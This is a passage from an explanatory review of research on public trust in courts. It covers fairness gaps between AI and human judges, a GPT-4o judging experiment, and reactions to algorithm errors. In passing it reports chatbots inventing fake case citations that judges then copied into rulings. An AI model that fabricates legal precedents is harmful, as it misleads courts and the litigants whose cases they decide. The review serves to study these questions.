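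None of this is unique to AI. A judge who copies a fake case from a lawyer's brief without looking it up is as careless as one who copies it from a chatbot.

The four elements assume that the judge made the decision, but that assumption may not hold when a judge uses AI. Litigants hand decision control to a person appointed by law. A judge who reaches a conclusion and then asks a chatbot for a supporting citation has still made the decision. But if the chatbot wrote the reasoning and the judge only signed it, the builder could fairly complain that no judge had decided her case, even if every citation was correct. She will rarely be able to tell which happened. Judge Wingate's description of Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", for example, could fit either.

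### Do people just mind wrong results?

A simpler account is that people want courts to get the answer right and care about procedure only as far as it helps. If real precedents also support the homeowner, the fake one does little more than embarrass the court. If the builder should have won, the court has cost her money, and it hardly matters to her whether a chatbot or a tired clerk made the mistake.

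The best evidence for this account comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. In one of their studies, described by MacCoun, people judged the verdict in an ambiguous criminal case partly by whether the defendant had received due process. But when people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a guilty verdict was unfair however good the trial had been. Skitka argues that process matters less once people hold a moral conviction about the right result. MacCoun doubts that this explanation is complete, because litigants presumably feel strongly about their own cases too, yet both winners and losers respond to how the court treats them.

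Tyler and Sevier compared the two accounts in a 2012 survey of 1,603 American adults. They asked how fairly courts make decisions and treat people, how often courts free the guilty or convict the innocent, and whether punishments should be harsher. They then checked which answers went with seeing the courts as legitimate. Procedural fairness had the strongest link, especially the sense that judges are trustworthy and concerned about people. Perceived accuracy had a separate link, which was stronger than the link for views on punishment.

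However, the survey is a poor test of whether people care about just results. Its questions about punishment covered people's own views, such as whether they support the death penalty, and someone can support the death penalty without thinking that courts sentence badly. The weak result for just punishment may therefore be due to the questions. The finding on accuracy is more relevant to AI errors. It suggests that a reputation for mistakes would harm courts even if judges remained courteous and attentive.

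### Loyalty as a cushion

The third account starts from David Easton's idea of diffuse support, meaning loyalty to an institution that doesn't depend on agreeing with each decision. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira applied this idea to courts. Their best-known test came after the US Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. With a colleague, they found no general collapse in loyalty to the Court. People who were already loyal tended to think the decision was based on law, even when they had wanted the other candidate to win. Gibson and Caldeira argue that learning about courts usually builds this loyalty, because people also absorb the symbols, such as robes and formal courtrooms, that set judges apart from politicians.

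If loyalty to courts survived that decision, it should probably survive a fake citation in a dispute over a builder's bill. Most people will never hear of the case, and those who do can blame the judge without giving up on courts.

Some recent figures fit this account. Patterson, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *To Know Courts Is to Love Them?*, measured legitimacy with questions such as whether it might be better to do away with courts that made a lot of unpopular rulings. In their March 2025 survey, Americans who had served on a jury in the past five years rated their state's courts about 9 percentage points higher on legitimacy than those who had not. The people who knew most about government rated them about 14 points higher than those who knew least. But people who already respect courts may be more willing to serve on juries and learn about government, so these gaps don't show that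 familiarity creates loyalty.

The same researchers also show that goodwill toward courts can decline. In 2005, 75% of Americans had at least moderate trust that the Supreme Court acted in the public's interest, and by 2023 only 53% did. In March 2025 the figure was 41%, but the question had changed to ask about the interests of "people like you", which may explain part of the last drop. Trust in state courts fell much less, from 62% in 2006 to 53% in 2025, and it hardly differs between Republicans and Democrats. These questions measure trust rather than loyalty, so they are only a rough guide to how much goodwill the courts have left.

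### Does fair treatment cause trust?

Under the loyalty account, the Chicago results could also mean that people see courts' procedures as fair because they already respect the courts. Gibson made this argument in 1989, using a national survey. He found a correlation of 0.42 between procedural fairness and legitimacy, and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

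Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that this was what their theory predicted. If fairness raises legitimacy, and legitimacy in turn raises acceptance, the link between the two ends of the chain should be the product of the two steps:

0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06.

Gibson's figures therefore don't refute the theory, but they also don't show whether perceived fairness causes legitimacy or the reverse. If legitimacy caused both perceived fairness and acceptance, the expected link between those two would still be 0.42 × 0.15.

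The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made a broader version of this criticism in 2017, mostly about policing. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to see authorities as legitimate and to obey the law. But they argued that researchers had not established that changing how officials behave would change people's views of authorities or their obedience to the law. A third factor, such as upbringing, might shape both how people remember their treatment and how they behave. Tyler had noted in the Chicago article that his data were correlational and his conclusions therefore tentative.

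Overlapping survey questions can make the link between procedural fairness and legitimacy look stronger than it is. Tyler and Sevier's survey measured procedural fairness partly by asking whether courts decide "based upon the law and not their personal biases or opinions". It measured legitimacy partly by asking whether judges decide "based upon their prejudices or personal opinions". Someone who thinks judges are prejudiced will give low ratings on both, whether or not one affects the other.

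Defenders of the theory have two good replies. First, the laboratory studies avoid this problem because the researchers chose the procedure. In the 1990 experiment, for example, the researchers decided when students could speak. Second, procedure also predicts what people do when real money is at stake. MacCoun cites a study of arbitration in federal courts in nine states, where litigants could accept the award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more closely linked to how fair they thought the hearing was (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). He concludes that fairness and legitimacy almost certainly affect each other.

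The evidence linking trust to acceptance of decisions is weaker for obedience than for attitudes. In a California survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authority's motives was strongly linked to willingness to accept its decisions (0.46) but only weakly to actual compliance (0.12). Tyler and Huo pointed out that people may also comply because they fear punishment. An AI error could therefore leave many people resentful while nearly all of them still pay their fines.

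It is also unclear how much of this applies to people who only read about a case. In Tyler and Sevier's survey, just 6% had been criminal defendants in the past two years, and 3% had gone to court to settle a dispute or collect money. In 1993 the political scientist Jeffery Mondak gave people different descriptions of how scrupulous the Supreme Court's procedures were and found no effect on its legitimacy. MacCoun gives this experiment little weight because Mondak could not change how the Court behaved. It deserves more weight for AI errors, since nearly everyone who learns of one will hear about it secondhand.

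### What each account predicts

| | Procedural justice | Wrong results | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake citation in a ruling with the right result | Trust falls because nobody checked | Little change | The judge's rating may fall, but loyalty to courts holds |
| An error that changes the result | Trust falls further | Trust falls sharply | Loyalty still holds, unless such errors pile up |
| An AI error and a human error with the same result | AI is worse if it suggests less effort, or that the judge did not decide | No difference | No difference in loyalty |
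| Who reacts most | People who feel that the court ignored or slighted them | People who think the wrong side won | People who had little loyalty to begin with |

More than one account could be right, because they are partly about different attitudes. The builder, like the tenant with the faulty eviction order, could think less of the judge and still believe that people must obey courts.

The clearest disagreement is over AI and human errors that lead to the same result. To test it, researchers could tell some people that a judge misread a real precedent and others that a judge cited one a chatbot had invented, while keeping the outcome the same. If people reacted more harshly to the invented precedent, that would count against the view that only results matter. But the judge who cited it was also more careless, so to test whether people object to AI as such, the other judge's error would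 have to be equally careless, such as copying a fake case from a brief without looking it up. If people still judged the chatbot version more harshly, the most likely reason would be that they doubted whether a judge had decided the case at all.

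## Do people trust AI in judging less even when nothing has gone wrong?

Measuring how much an AI error reduces trust requires knowing how much people trusted AI in judging beforehand. In most American experiments, people rate an AI judge as less fair than a human judge who decides the same case the same way. This difference, the *fairness gap*, is small to moderate, and people mind AI much less when a human judge only consults it. A few studies from other countries found no preference for human judges.

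Nearly all the evidence comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write a short story about a case, change one detail, such as who decides it, and show each version to a different, randomly assigned group. Because the groups differ only by chance, a clear difference in their answers should come from the changed detail.

### The same case before a human and an AI

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories in which a legal decision went against a man. In one, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another, a court refused him bail on a marijuana charge. In the third, a court gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. Half of the readers were told that a human had made the decision, and half that an algorithm had. The stories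 described both as very good at the job.

Readers then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the type of case matters. A repeat of the bail story with 5,086 people found a gap of 0.58.

In that larger experiment, the human judge's average fairness rating was about 4.8 and the algorithm's was about 4.2, both slightly on the fair side of the midpoint. Judging from the paper's standard errors, the gap is about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the algorithm's reader would give the higher rating roughly four times in ten, leaving out ties.

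Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, found a bigger difference when participants imagined the case as their own. They asked 608 Americans, and then another 1,214, to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed, each from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the four ratings to measure trust. In the second experiment, the human scored 6.58 and the algorithm 5.65, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

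People's willingness to file for the divorce fell by twice as much, from 8.3 to 5.4 on an 11-point scale, or about one standard deviation, even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. But a couple needs a court to get divorced, and the question offered no alternative, so a low answer may reflect dislike of the algorithm more than a plan to stay married.

### How far a hearing and a clear explanation help

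Chen and colleagues also varied the procedure. In half of the stories, John had a hearing. He explained his side in person if the judge was human, or spoke to a computer that transcribed his words if an algorithm was deciding. Separately, half of the decisions were interpretable, meaning that the judge or algorithm had followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. In the other half, the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms.

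In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.30. Neither effect differed significantly between the human and the algorithm. Now compare an AI judge that offers both with a human judge who offers neither. If the two benefits simply add up, the AI's rating relative to the human's is

−0.58 + 0.29 + 0.30 ≈ 0.

People would see an AI judge that holds hearings and explains its decisions as about as fair as a human judge who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But when human judges also hold hearings and explain themselves, people again see them as fairer than the AI. The result is most relevant where the human alternative is poor, such as a small claim that an overworked court decides on paper with little explanation.

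The benefit of a hearing before a machine is surprising, because Lind and Tyler thought people value being heard as a sign that their community takes them seriously, and a transcription program seems unable to show that. The story may have increased the benefit, though, by assuring readers that the hearing let the algorithm evaluate John's "credibility and emotions". A real defendant, who would have to talk to the computer with his own freedom at stake, may also be harder to satisfy than the readers were.

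About a fifth of readers could not correctly say afterwards whether John had received a hearing, so the effect on those who noticed is probably larger than 0.29.

### Why people rate the AI lower

One explanation is that people think machines are cold and can't understand a litigant. Another is that they think machines will get the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking readers how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether the judge understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had had a say. They then estimated how much of the gap each answer could account for:

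| Belief about the judge | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Thoroughness | 27% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12% |
| John's sense of having a say | 2% |

Based on these figures, people rate the AI lower mainly because they doubt that it does the job well, even though the story told them it was highly accurate.

The estimates are less certain than the gap itself. Readers rated fairness first and accuracy later, so someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge could have lowered the accuracy rating to match. The estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing else, such as a general suspicion of technology, affects both ratings. The researchers adjusted for readers' trust in legal authorities but say they cannot verify this assumption.

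Still, a poll suggests that many people expect AI to make mistakes in court. In 2025, the National Center for State Courts asked 1,000 registered American voters which of two statements about AI came closer to their view. According to Law360's *Judges On AI*, 51% chose the pessimistic one, that AI would make errors more likely and the court would miss some of them. A revealed AI error would confirm what these people already believed.

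People also expect computers to be harsh. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six American experiments with 2,664 people. In one, a bus company was on trial for running over a woman's dog, and the evidence against it was 85% reliable. Participants rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.3 out of 7 if a computer judged the case, 4.6 if a human did and 4.4 if they judged it themselves. In a later experiment, a taxi had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital. Participants expected a computer to act on limited evidence more readily than a human would, and the difference was larger for punishing the taxi company than for rewarding it.

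This could explain some of the fairness gap, because John Smith lost in every story. Readers who think computers convict too easily may have suspected that the algorithm never gave him a proper chance. Chen and colleagues did not test a version in which he won, so their data can't show whether the gap would shrink when the AI is lenient.

The divorce experiments give more support to the idea that people find machines cold. Yalcin and colleagues told some readers about technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and others about emotional ones, such as a spouse's mental health problems. Only the emotional complications lowered trust in the algorithm. In the second experiment, both kinds lowered trust in the human judge. The extra distrust of the algorithm in emotional cases was small compared with the overall gap in trust between the algorithm and the human judge, which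 appeared even when the couple agreed on everything.

### When the AI only advises

In the known incidents of AI errors in court rulings, a human judge was responsible for the decision, so experiments in which AI helps a judge are closer to what courts do than experiments with a robot judge.

*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) compared a judge who relied entirely on expertise, one who combined expertise with an AI tool, and one who relied entirely on the tool. Half of the 1,800 American participants read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision.

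| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Positive minus negative words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The differences between columns are all statistically significant. Consulting the tool lowered the judge's scores on the first two measures by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and relying on it completely lowered them by about two-fifths.

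Readers reacted much more strongly on the third measure, for which they chose words that fitted the story from a list that included positive words such as "honesty" and negative ones such as "biased". The judge who relied on AI alone scored more than one standard deviation below the judge who relied on expertise alone.

The discrepancy likely arises because each of the first two measures includes only one question about the decision in the story. The rest are statements about judges as a group, such as "Judges are fair and impartial". Reading about one judge who hands a decision to AI can badly damage people's opinion of that judge without changing their view of the profession much. This fits the distinction between specific and diffuse support. The small drop in the "legitimacy" score therefore doesn't show that readers were unconcerned about what this judge did.

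In Britain, people were mildly in favor of AI as an adviser. Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, asked 2,864 people in the UK whether criminal courts should use AI risk scores when deciding whether to release prisoners early. Support averaged 3.24 out of 5, and it did not differ significantly between versions where the judge had to take the score into account and versions where the judge could ignore it. Only the type of developer mattered. People preferred tools developed by a public institution, which allows more oversight, to tools developed by a private company.

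Every version of this story included AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a court more without it. It does show that a short discussion could reduce their approval. After answering, participants chatted online for seven minutes with two others who had read the same version. A fifth of those who chatted changed their answer, and opinion became more skeptical overall. Most participants had initially supported AI, so the skeptics seem to have been more persuasive.

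People also prefer AI as an adviser outside the courts. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, reports that people tend to support AI more when it adds to human abilities than when it replaces human judgment. In law, *Algorithms in the court* cites a study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach in which people did not trust a fully automated judicial process.

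But even the judge who combined AI with expertise did worse than the judge who used no AI. Having a human in charge reduces people's objections but doesn't remove them.

### Do Black Americans see AI judging differently?

AI might appeal to people who expect human judges to be biased against them, or it might put them off because a tool trained on past decisions can reproduce the same bias. Fine and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants to find out. According to their abstract, Black participants showed greater trust and perceived fairness in "AI-augmented decisions".

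The results don't really support this claim. Black participants gave higher average legitimacy ratings (3.30) than White (3.21) and Hispanic (3.19) participants, but these averages include everyone who read about a judge using no AI. For the claim to hold, AI use would have to reduce support for a judge less among Black participants than among the others. The researchers tested for this difference and did not find a statistically significant one for either legitimacy (p = 0.18) or procedural justice (p = 0.09).

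There was a significant three-way interaction in the procedural justice scores between race, the judge's use of AI and whether the case was about bail or sentencing. The effect of AI on different groups may therefore depend on the type of decision, but one such result is weak evidence that any group is more open to AI judging.

The study also found that participants who thought judges trusted AI tools tended to trust them more themselves, and that this link was stronger among Black than White participants. The researchers suggest that judges' endorsement shapes public trust. The link could equally arise because people who trust AI assume judges do too.

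### Studies that found no preference for human judges

The clearest exception comes from Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked people to choose between prison and a suspended sentence for a murderer, after a judge and an AI had made opposite recommendations. If people followed the judge more than the AI, they should have chosen prison more often when the judge recommended it than when the AI did.

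They weren't, in either of two experiments. The defendant's situation did matter. People leaned toward prison for a woman who had killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him (5.20 on a scale from 1 to 8), and away from it for a woman whose husband had beaten her (3.43). The second experiment, about a man who killed his mother, gave the same result.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people gave the judge and the AI equal weight, but people may have given neither any weight. The recommendations always clashed, so a person who ignored both would give the same answers as one who weighed both equally, and there was no comparison group without recommendations. The researchers also excluded more than half of the participants for failing at least one of three attention checks, which left 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second.

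Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier Japanese study that found some preference for humans. Hayashi and colleagues asked people to sentence a defendant for robbery and homicide. Participants deferred to both human experts and AI, but more to the humans when the humans wanted a heavier sentence in the more crucial decisions. In another of Watamura's experiments, a robot judge who showed empathy toward the defendant earned as much trust as a human judge. In a Dutch experiment with 958 people, participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

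AI may even seem better at discouraging crime. For *Perceptions of Justice* (Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, 2024), students at a university, probably in France, recruited 209 friends, relatives and fellow students. They read about either someone who got two hours of community service for refusing to clean up after a dog or someone who got a year in prison for setting fire to dry grass. They thought the dog owner's punishment would discourage others more if an AI had chosen it, but there was no significant difference for the fire.

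The same participants rated the punishments as about equally fair whether they came from a judge (5.16 out of 7) or an AI (5.01). With about a hundred people per group, the study could easily have missed a gap of half a point. Its participants were rating the fairness of the punishment, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about the procedure. A person can think that two hours of street cleaning is fair and still dislike having an AI impose it.

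### Why the results differ

The AI's role explains part of the disagreement. Reactions were most negative when AI decided alone, as in the divorce experiments, and mildest when it gave a risk score to a judge in Britain or one of two recommendations to a citizen in Japan. Yalcin and colleagues cite research by Sela on online dispute resolution that fits this pattern. People saw the process as fair when software mediated, helping the parties reach an agreement, but not when it arbitrated, deciding for them.

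It is less clear whether the type of case matters. Fine and colleagues found that readers chose less favorable words for AI use in sentencing than in bail, and the divorce experiments found more distrust in emotional cases. But Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between a case about a camera and a manslaughter sentencing, and the Japanese murder cases were as emotional as any. So the stakes alone can't explain why one study finds a gap and another doesn't.

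How researchers make the comparison could matter more. In the studies by Chen, Yalcin and Fine, each person read about only one judge, human or AI. People who read about a robot judge will probably compare it with judges from real life or television. The Japanese participants saw a judge and an AI side by side, with the same information about the defendant, and had to make their own decision. They had more reason to think about the murderer and less reason to think about whether a machine should be in the courtroom.

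Timing is another possible explanation. Chen, Yalcin and Hüning all did their research before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Watamura and colleagues suggest that people have since become used to AI and object to it less. However, the 2025 results from Fine and colleagues still show a preference for human expertise in the United States.

Most of these people were also imagining a case, and going through a real one could change their views in either direction. A litigant might find an AI judge quick and painless, or find that talking to a computer about losing custody of a child is much worse than it sounded in a survey. Sela questioned people after they had used the software, and they still disliked it as an arbitrator, which is some evidence that people object to AI deciding cases even after they have experienced it.

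The stories also barely cover the technology behind recent court errors. They mostly describe algorithms that predict behavior or apply the law to a file. A judge asking a chatbot to find precedents is less dramatic than AI deciding who goes to prison, so people may care less about it unless the precedents turn out to be fake.

### Is an AI judge actually worse?

People's doubts about AI judges may or may not be justified. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how an AI decides a case, not how people feel about it. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model now several generations old, an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

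The appeal concerned an officer convicted of helping an army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether he was guilty only if he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction. Others received one that did, which supported overturning it. In one version of the case, the defendant regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude should have had little or no bearing on the legal question.

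GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
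| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent and not to the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. The judges were much kinder to the sympathetic defendant when the precedent was against him. Posner and Saran conclude that the model judges competently and applies precedent correctly.

That is a little generous, since GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three times in four when the precedent pointed the other way. Posner and Saran note that it may be biased toward agreeing with the lower court, and the students followed the precedent more closely than it did. The judges' figures are also imprecise, because each version had only about eight judges. Oddly, they convicted the sympathetic man more often when the precedent favored him, but this may be due to chance.

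Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, apparently because they voted to overturn when they meant to uphold. GPT-4o never made this mistake, but the judges had to finish within an hour. GPT-4o could not take in all the documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment. Later models can handle longer texts, and Posner and Saran got largely the same results when they tried numerous other models.

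These results give little support to the public's suspicion that AI is bad at applying the law, though they suggest that it gives little weight to the individual defendant. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. The instruction did not make its decisions more humane, and it made them less consistent, because they no longer clearly depended on the precedent.

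Whether that is a flaw depends partly on one's view of judging. Formalists, who think judges should apply the law as written, would prefer the machine's record here. Others think good judges sometimes depart from precedent to avoid an unjust result. But in some decisions both camps should want the judge to consider the person being judged. The sentencing rules in Chen and colleagues' manslaughter story, for example, required the court to consider John's character, his history and whether he was under great stress, so a judge who ignored those factors would be misapplying the law.

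The experiment also didn't require GPT-4o to find relevant cases, the task that has caused the most embarrassment in real courts. Posner and Saran supplied the precedent, the statute and both sides' arguments. A model that applies a real precedent well can still invent one when it has to find its own.

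## Are AI mistakes judged more harshly than human ones, and who is blamed?

Americans tend to rate an AI judge as less fair than a human judge before either has made a mistake. The *error penalty* is the further fall in trust that a mistake causes. People seem to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after a mistake, but they are less inclined to blame the machine. When a judge follows bad advice from an algorithm, people blame the judge at least as much as if there had been no algorithm.

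### Separating the error penalty from the fairness gap

Imagine an experiment in which four groups of people read about the same case and rate their trust in the judge from 1 to 7. The judge is either a human or an AI, and either makes a mistake or doesn't. These numbers are invented:

| | No error | After an error | Error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| AI judge | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
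| Difference | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The AI judge ends up a full point below the human. But it was already 0.7 points behind when neither had made a mistake, so the error adds only 0.3:

(4.3 − 3.2) − (5.0 − 4.2) = 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

Most of the one-point gap between the AI and human judges that made mistakes would come from a general dislike of AI judges, which fewer mistakes might not remove. A researcher who showed people only those two judges might wrongly conclude that people punish AI errors far more harshly than human ones.

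Detecting the extra 0.3 points takes a much larger experiment. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about 35 people in each of two groups, or 70 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.3-point difference between two error penalties takes about 785 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all, because the effect is smaller and the calculation adds up the chance variation of four groups instead of two. A small study that finds no difference between AI and human errors may therefore have missed a real one.

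### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

The best-known evidence that people judge machines more harshly than humans comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* examines why people often prefer a human forecaster to a statistical formula that forecasts better.

In their first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They used details from real former students' applications to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Another group made 15 predictions themselves and then saw the true results. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

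People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves, even though those mistakes were larger. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions. The result was the same in later studies, where people ranked US states by airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model.

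Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. Because one group had seen no predictions, the data allow a calculation like the one in the invented example. The table compares that group with the people who had seen only the model's predictions or only the human's.

| Study | Human forecaster | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human | Difference |
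|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students | The participant | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 3a: airline passengers | The participant | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| 3b: repeat of 3a with more people | The participant | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4: students | Someone else | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

In every study, confidence in the model fell more than confidence in the human. People who had seen no predictions trusted the model more than the human, so a prior dislike of machines can't explain the larger drop.

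Study 4 is the most relevant to courts because participants compared the model with a stranger. In the other studies they compared it with themselves, and most people judge themselves leniently. But Study 4 gives only weak support to the idea that people forgive humans more easily. Confidence in the stranger also fell significantly, and the remaining difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance, with only about 90 people in each group. Still, participants who had seen the model err were less likely to bet on it.

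*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes a later experiment by Prahl and Van Swol that tested the effect of a single bad mistake. People made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone got the same bad advice. People then reduced their use of the computer's advice more than the person's.

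These experiments measured whether people would keep relying on a forecaster. People can stop using a tool without feeling that it has wronged anyone, and a litigant who receives a faulty ruling usually can't switch to another judge.

### Less forgiveness and less blame

Renier and colleagues asked about a wider range of reactions. Their participants, from Britain, Ireland and the United States, read about a man who lost out on a job or a mortgage because either a human or an algorithm made a mistake in screening his application. The analysis covered 709 people, who answered on scales from 1 to 5.

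| Reaction | Human error | Algorithm error |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative emotions | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Accountability | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Fire the person / stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People blamed the algorithm less but also forgave it less, which is consistent if they treat it as a faulty product. People don't forgive a faulty product, and few would hold it morally responsible, but they might well get rid of it.

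The largest gap is in the last row, but part of it probably has nothing to do with the error. Firing someone takes away their livelihood, a concern that doesn't apply to switching off software. The gap didn't extend to the company, which people were about equally willing to keep using whether an employee or an algorithm had made the mistake.

The experiment had no version in which the human or the algorithm handled John's application correctly, so it only compared how acceptable people found each one's error. Some of those who found the algorithm's error less acceptable may have objected to algorithms screening applicants at all.

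### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A common explanation for the harsher reactions is that people expect humans to make mistakes but machines to be perfect. Psychologists call this belief the *perfect automation schema*. On this view, a machine's mistake is more surprising, so it changes people's opinions more.

Renier and colleagues tested this idea by telling some participants that the algorithm usually did better than humans and others that it did about equally well. If high expectations caused the harshness, the second group should have been more lenient, but they found the error no more acceptable and felt no better about it. Being told that an algorithm is as good as a human may not change a lifelong assumption about computers, though, so this test doesn't rule out the explanation.

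The idea that people expect machines to be perfect fits AI in court less well than it fits a calculator. In the National Center for State Courts' poll, about half of voters already thought AI would make errors more likely. These voters should be less surprised to hear that AI invented a precedent, so on this theory their opinion of AI should fall less. But they might still trust AI least, because their opinion of it was already low.

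Another explanation is that people expect humans, but not machines, to learn from their mistakes. Reich and colleagues found support for this, as people became more accepting of algorithms they saw learning from mistakes. People may expect an embarrassed judge to be more careful, whereas a chatbot that invents one case may well invent another. But developers do release better models, and in tests by Liu and colleagues the share of fake citations fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o before rising again.

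People may also judge mistakes more harshly when the method is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler tested this in two studies with 1,199 Americans (*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, 2025). In the first, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, including 30 from students who later failed. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that human officers were the usual method, used for ten years and by 85% of colleges. Others read the same about algorithms.

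When humans were the usual method, people rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points worse on a six-point scale that combined seriousness and concern. When algorithms were the usual method, the gap shrank to 0.31. The effect on which method people recommended for the future was larger:

| Usual method | Recommended the human after human errors | Recommended the algorithm after its errors |
|---|---|---|
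| Humans | 55% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 18% | 19% |

The preference reversed in the second study, which was about finding faulty loudspeakers. When algorithms were the usual method, 31% recommended the algorithm after it made mistakes, while 7% recommended the human after the same mistakes.

The story also told people that the whole system depended on the usual method, which gave them a practical reason to keep it. Tariq and colleagues, like Renier, had no version without errors. The result may also not last, because it depends so much on what people regard as normal. A judge's use of a chatbot is still unusual enough to make the news. If it becomes as ordinary as searching a legal database, people may react to the chatbot's mistakes much as they do to a clerk's.

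### When people are less outraged at the machine

Several studies find that people react less strongly when a machine does something wrong than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on sexism in hiring. In one, 770 Americans read that a technology company had hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had given them low ratings. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist gave the ratings and 61 when the algorithm did.

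The difference seems to come from the motives people attribute to each decision-maker. People thought the specialist was more prejudiced than the algorithm, and the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for this belief. The result was not significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. With the larger sample, it was significant after a correction for testing twice. In a Norwegian sample of 155 technology workers, the gap was largest among those who said they knew the most about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain it.

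One of the eight studies measured outrage at the company both before and after people learned of the discrimination, which makes it a real version of the invented example:

| Who screened applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

The "after" column shows slightly more outrage at the company with the algorithm, though the difference is not statistically significant. People already disliked the use of an algorithm before anything had gone wrong, and learning of the discrimination raised outrage by about eight points less for the algorithm than for the human. The fairness gap and the error penalty were therefore in opposite directions, which can't be seen from the final scores alone.

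Bigman and colleagues warn that the question may have changed meaning partway through. People who said they were angry at the company's hiring practices may at first have been objecting to the algorithm and later to the sexism.

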